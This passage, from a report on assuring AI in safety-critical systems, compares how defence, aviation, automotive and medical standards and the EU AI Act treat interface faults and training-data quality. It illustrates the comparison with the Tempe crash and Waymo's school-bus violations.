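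In the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A written ODD with the entry "pedestrians anywhere on the road" would have given testers a reason to try such a crossing. Whether they would also have tried it at night with a bicycle depends on how many conditions they combined. People often cite Tempe as a case of missing training data, which may have contributed. A classifier that had seen few people pushing bicycles could well have kept changing its classification as this one did, but the findings do not establish that this was the reason. More images also would not have removed the one-second delay or preserved the record of the pedestrian's earlier positions.

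### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the taxi was pulling out of, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

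The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. The district also gathered some of its buses in a car park that month so that Waymo could record their lights and stop arms, according to *Wired*, but it reported more violations in January 2026. The NTSB began its own investigation that month.

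The recall treated the problem as a software fault, and neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had attributed it to training data in anything published by the spring of 2026. In one January case, the NTSB's preliminary account points to an error by a remote worker, who answered a query from the taxi by wrongly saying that the bus did not have its signals on. The taxi then drove on. Other cases may have involved faults in perception, faults in the rules for deciding when to move again, or gaps in the data, and each of these causes would need a different remedy. The Atlanta taxi stopped at first, so a simple failure to recognise school buses does not convincingly explain that case.

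The session in the car park shows how hard it is to collect representative data even for a known hazard. It could supply the light patterns and the shape of the stop arms, but a bus parked on an open surface doesn't provide the view from a half-blocked driveway or the traffic and children around a real stop.

Waymo's total mileage cannot show whether a later update has solved the problem, because most of those miles involve no school bus. The relevant measure is the number of stopped school buses the cars have encountered. To show a violation rate below 0.1 percent, Waymo would need about 3,000 such encounters without a violation, all since the latest relevant software change and on the kinds of street where the buses stop.

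## What do standards and regulators require of interfaces and training data?

The documents that govern defence systems, aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices mostly let the developer decide how much evidence is enough, such as how many stopped school buses a driverless car must handle correctly before it carries passengers. They can be compared by which interface faults the developer must analyse, what the developer must show about the training data, who checks the work, and whether compliance is compulsory. A standard binds a company only when a law or contract requires it, and guidance usually leaves the company free to meet the same aim in another way.

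### Defence

MIL-STD-882E, currently in the Air Force's 2023 version (Change 1), binds a US contractor through the contract. According to the Department of Defense, if a contract names the standard but none of its tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. These include the level-of-rigor work on software. The functional and subsystem hazard analyses, in which a contractor would look for interface faults, are separate tasks, so the program office must request them by name and then review the results.

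MIL-STD-882E, the military standard for system safety, says little about training data. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, states that contractors must assess hazards from AI and autonomy. But Green (2023) pointed out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the standard contains no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force drafted a replacement, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021 with a cover letter that called existing guidance on the subject "woefully lacking", but the draft's criticality index for AI was unfinished. MIL-STD-882E Change 1 remains in use, and 2024 slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, list reviewing and updating the standard among a joint-service group's tasks. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing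 from the car industry's standard in the meantime, because the military standard defines few specific measures for each level of risk.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is an internal directive that all ministry staff must apply from the outset of any project whose requirements lead to the use of AI. Its definition of software includes "all relevant data", which makes it harder for a program to finish its safety work without examining the dataset. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, staff must identify how military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for, and test whether its performance drops.

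The UK Ministry of Defence relies mainly on two older standards for safety analysis, including that of interfaces. These are Def Stan 00-055 on programmable elements and Def Stan 00-056 on safety management. The officials responsible for a risk decide whether the evidence is adequate. A project may depart from a requirement it cannot meet if staff assess and manage the extra risk. The directive deliberately has no scale of dependability, so two officials could reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for the same component.

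### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out data-management objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Applicants should document quality requirements for all training and test data. These cover the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, traceability and representativeness, and the independence of the training and test sets. They also cover protection against corruption while the data are stored, processed or transmitted, so EASA addresses interface corruption in the pipeline that builds the dataset as well as in the aircraft.

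An industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to turn such objectives into a development process. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) described its structure in 2025, when the standard was still forthcoming. The standard deals first with components that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Existing standards for aircraft systems and their safety assessment still largely cover interface faults.

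De Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus illustrate the process with a hypothetical detector that finds an aircraft approaching a tanker to refuel. The system has to work in clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this into four lighting conditions (sunny and cloudy mornings, sunny and cloudy afternoons), then require each condition to supply a quarter of the images and each image to carry a lighting label. A reader can therefore trace each share of the dataset to a flight condition. The labeling step looks weak, however, because the engineers assign the label by an image's average brightness, which would probably not separate a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon.

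None of this is binding on aircraft makers yet. EASA plans to begin with soft law, such as detailed specifications, and published a first proposal in November 2025. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, so national military regulators would have to adopt or adapt the process.

### Road vehicles

The car industry divides the problem among three documents. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. It includes the most concrete list of interface faults in any of the standards discussed here. Engineers consider whether a message could be lost, repeated, delayed, inserted, corrupted, out of order or sent to the wrong address, and whether only some of the receivers might get it. A counter in each message exposes loss, repetition and wrong order, a time limit exposes delay, and a checksum exposes most corruption. (A checksum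 is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver calculates again.)

A photograph taken through a muddy lens can pass all these defences, because the camera sends the bad picture correctly. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this case and other hazards that arise without a malfunction, from limits of performance or foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers take a dataset through requirements, design, implementation, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance, and must be able to trace each safety requirement for the AI to a requirement on the dataset and back.

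All three are voluntary unless a customer or an approval authority requires them. ISO 26262 calls for the assessor of the highest-risk functions to be independent of the department that developed the product.

### Components classed as not safety-related

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity (S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to control (C0 to C3). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), meaning ordinary quality control is enough. Engineers often leave QM components out of further safety work.

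In February 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues argued that this is a mistake when the component uses AI. In their hands-off driving example, the software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. They rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. With the same severity and controllability, E3 would give level A and E4 would give level B. The QM label therefore depends on an estimate of how often drivers use such roads, and could become wrong if customers change where they drive.

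Under ISO 21448, a low exposure rating does not end the analysis. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the engineers must still estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a limit. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds this limit, which weakens their argument. Their example shows that a QM component can contribute to a serious collision, but not how often this happens or that every QM component needs the full analysis.

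Several of the requirements they derive for the component concern interfaces. If any sensor supplies no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the software must give more weight to the others. If the car has not received a map update for 24 hours, it must not drive in full autonomy without an adequate offline map.

Another requirement sets two limits that can conflict. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99 percent figure allows 1,800 errors in that time, so a supplier who tested only against that figure could deliver a component that far exceeds the limit of one.

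The same reasoning applies outside the car industry. An analyst using MIL-STD-882E could put a learned component in the category for software with no safety impact, and its training data would then go unexamined too. A sensible compromise would be to check every learned component briefly for hazards that can arise without a malfunction, and to do the full analysis only where the check finds such a hazard.

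### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance on interfaces and on AI. In its 2017 guidance on devices that exchange data, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how a device handles delayed, corrupted, wrongly formatted or unsynchronised data. The hospital warning score that received lactate in the wrong unit would be a natural case to examine under this guidance.

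The FDA published its main guidance on AI-enabled device software as a draft in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the test data independent, for instance by using different hospitals from those that supplied the training data. FDA guidance only makes recommendations, even when it is final. But the law requires many devices to pass FDA review before sale, so a manufacturer who doesn't follow the guidance has to persuade the reviewers in some other way.

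In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes, such as retraining on new data, and how it will manage the data and test the result. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but only if it follows the plan. This suits ageing datasets well because the manufacturer sets the test before anyone knows the result.

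ISO's *Medical devices*, a guide to applying the risk-management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning, covers data management, bias and the testing of trained models. It does not change ISO 14971's requirements.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only document here that makes the quality of training data a general legal duty. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must examine the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health and safety, and must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. Article 15, which bears on interfaces, requires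 systems to withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies as far as possible, and requires providers to guard against poisoned data.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed an amendment that year postponing them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

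The Act also has limited reach in safety-critical engineering. It excludes systems used solely for military purposes. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, but the EU must take it into account when writing rules for those sectors. Providers check their own compliance for most uses on the Act's list, including the water and electricity examples.

| Document | Interface faults | Training data | Who checks | Binding in December 2026? |
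|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Covered by tasks the contract must name | Nothing specific | Program office | Through a contract |
| JSP 936 | Left mainly to the Defence Standards | Part of the software | Owners of the risk | On ministry staff |
| EASA objectives, ED-324 | Left mainly to existing aircraft standards | Written quality requirements | EASA, for civil aircraft | No |
| ISO 26262 | A list of communication faults | Nothing specific | Independent assessor at the highest risk | Only if a customer or authority requires it |
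| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Poor sensor data without a malfunction | A dataset lifecycle with safety analysis | Developer, customer or authority | Only if a customer or authority requires it |
| FDA guidance | Late, corrupted or misformatted data | Origin, labels, independence, match to patients | FDA reviewers | No, but the review is |
| EU AI Act | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Provider or an outside body | Not yet |

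### Analysing data property by property

Most of these documents treat interfaces and datasets as separate subjects, but the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (current version 4.0, February 2026) covers both with one method. The club is a professional network based in Britain, and its working group on data began from the view that existing standards did not address data sufficiently.

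The guidance treats any body of data, such as a chart, a message or a training set, as something that can contribute to a hazard. It lists 24 properties that data may need, such as integrity, timeliness and traceability. A team decides which of these the system depends on for safety, then asks what would happen if the data lost each one. Whether a property has been lost depends on how the data is used, since an image recent enough for training may be far too old for steering.

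Here are six of the properties applied to the invented airport tractor, which travels at up to 25 km/h.

| Property | Training pictures | A camera frame in use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: correct and unaltered | A file conversion shifts the box around every person. | A memory fault blanks the left third of the frame. |
| Timeliness: as up to date as required | The pictures predate the orange vests. | The frame is two seconds old, and the tractor has moved 14 metres. |
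| Sequencing: in the order required | Order does not matter if the detector learns from single pictures. | Frames arrive out of order, and a person walking closer seems to be walking away. |
| Fidelity: a good match to the real thing | Simulated floodlights cast no shadows. | Mud on the lens hides a mechanic. |
| Suppression: never to be used again | Engineers retrain on pictures they had withdrawn for bad calibration. | After a restart, the tractor loads a withdrawn calibration file. |
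| "Goldilocks": neither too much nor too little | Two million near-identical frames leave reviewers no time to find the rare ones. | A faulty camera floods the network and delays the other cameras. |

The suppression row illustrates the method's value, because neither the Navy questions nor the usual HAZOP guide words would readily lead an analyst to ask whether discarded data might come back.

The Goldilocks property comes from a real case. A transmitter on a high-speed link between several safety-critical systems failed and filled the link with random noise. The receivers checked every message, but the designers had planned only for occasional errors. There was so much noise that several messages a second passed the checks by chance, and the resulting behaviour could have been lethal. For example, a 16-bit checksum accepts one random message in 65,536, so at 200,000 random messages a second,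 about three would get through every second. A 32-bit checksum would let one through roughly every six hours.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports another omission, from a 2020 hazard study. The team had established that the system would detect and reject bad data, but had not considered what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. The same question applies to any filter placed in front of a learned component.

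After finding the risks, the team gives each one a data safety assurance level from 1 to 4, based on severity and likelihood. The team judges likelihood by how directly the data could cause an accident, how far the system depends on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect or correct an error. This process is substantially the same as in the previous edition (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025), which explains it in detail. Higher levels call for stronger measures. For live data, for example, checksums are recommended at level 2 and highly recommended at levels 3 and 4.

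The lowest likelihood rating decides the result. That makes sense for the late camera frame because, although the tractor depends on it completely, a time-stamp check easily prevents the error once installed. The rule works badly for training data. A team could rate the likelihood as low because many people check the pictures, even though nobody photographed a kneeling mechanic and the people checking therefore cannot see one. Training data is a good case for departing from the method, which the club advises against following rigidly.

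The 2026 edition requires teams to consider missing and hidden data as a separate issue. The 2025 edition illustrates the danger with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights on which the rubber seals were damaged and saw no pattern. They had left out the flights without damage, which would have shown that damage was associated with cold weather.

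Compliance with the guidance is voluntary, and a standard with its own specific data objectives takes precedence over it. To claim conformance, an organisation must supply evidence for every objective marked "shall" and document an approved reason for departing from any marked "should". The guidance therefore works best as a supplement to other standards, for example by adding the questions about data that MIL-STD-882E lacks.

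### Who should set the number?

Most of the documents say developers should start from the intended use and its hazards, and those that cover training data in detail also call for traceable origins and independent test data. The documents tend not to specify what counts as sufficient. Article 10 calls for data that are "sufficiently" representative, and guidance from the University of York calls for sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that sufficiency is difficult to quantify and that there is no generally agreed principle for deciding when the risk from training data is as low as reasonably practicable.

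The argument against a fixed data quota is that systems differ too much. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that US defence programs state explicit claims about a system and support each with evidence. The top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. They leave many details open, including risk-assessment methods, so that developers can combine existing standards. They also point out that testing can need more data than is feasible to collect, which a fixed quota would not change.

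A universal percentage would also require different numbers of samples depending on the size of the dataset. If every dangerous condition had to make up 1 percent of the data, the tractor's developers would need 20,000 pictures of kneeling mechanics, while the Navy's mission planner would need only 150 samples.

Even a quota written for one project can leave gaps in the training data. In the refuelling example, 30 percent of images must show only F-15s, 30 percent only F-16s, 30 percent both and 10 percent neither, and each of the four lighting conditions must account for a quarter of the images. A set of 1,000 images could meet both rules even if all 250 cloudy-morning images showed only F-16s, so the detector would be trained without any images of F-15s on a cloudy morning.

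Fixed requirements are easier to enforce than open ones. A buyer can reject a dataset that lacks the required 200 pictures of kneeling mechanics, but will struggle to reject one for being insufficiently representative, especially after the supplier has spent the budget. Open wording also favours whoever argues more persuasively, and it lets a developer under time pressure judge the existing data sufficient. Kapusta and colleagues themselves expect their process to speed up the delivery of new systems mainly because of clear and consistent requirements, which is an argument for fixing at least some of them.

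A standard can reconcile the two positions by requiring each program to set its own numbers before it collects any data, derive them from the hazards, and have someone outside the development team approve them. Nagy's tables for the Navy already leave the figures to each program. The quota for the refuelling detector would need only one more line, a minimum for each combination of aircraft and lighting. Outside approval is essential because a developer who sets the number alone can set it low.

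Setting fixed limits requires less caution for interfaces than for training data. Engineers can calculate how far a vehicle travels in 200 milliseconds and measure whether a message arrived in time, so a time limit for a particular vehicle has a clear physical meaning. The number of images a detector needs depends on what it has already learned, and engineers usually find that number only by training and testing it.
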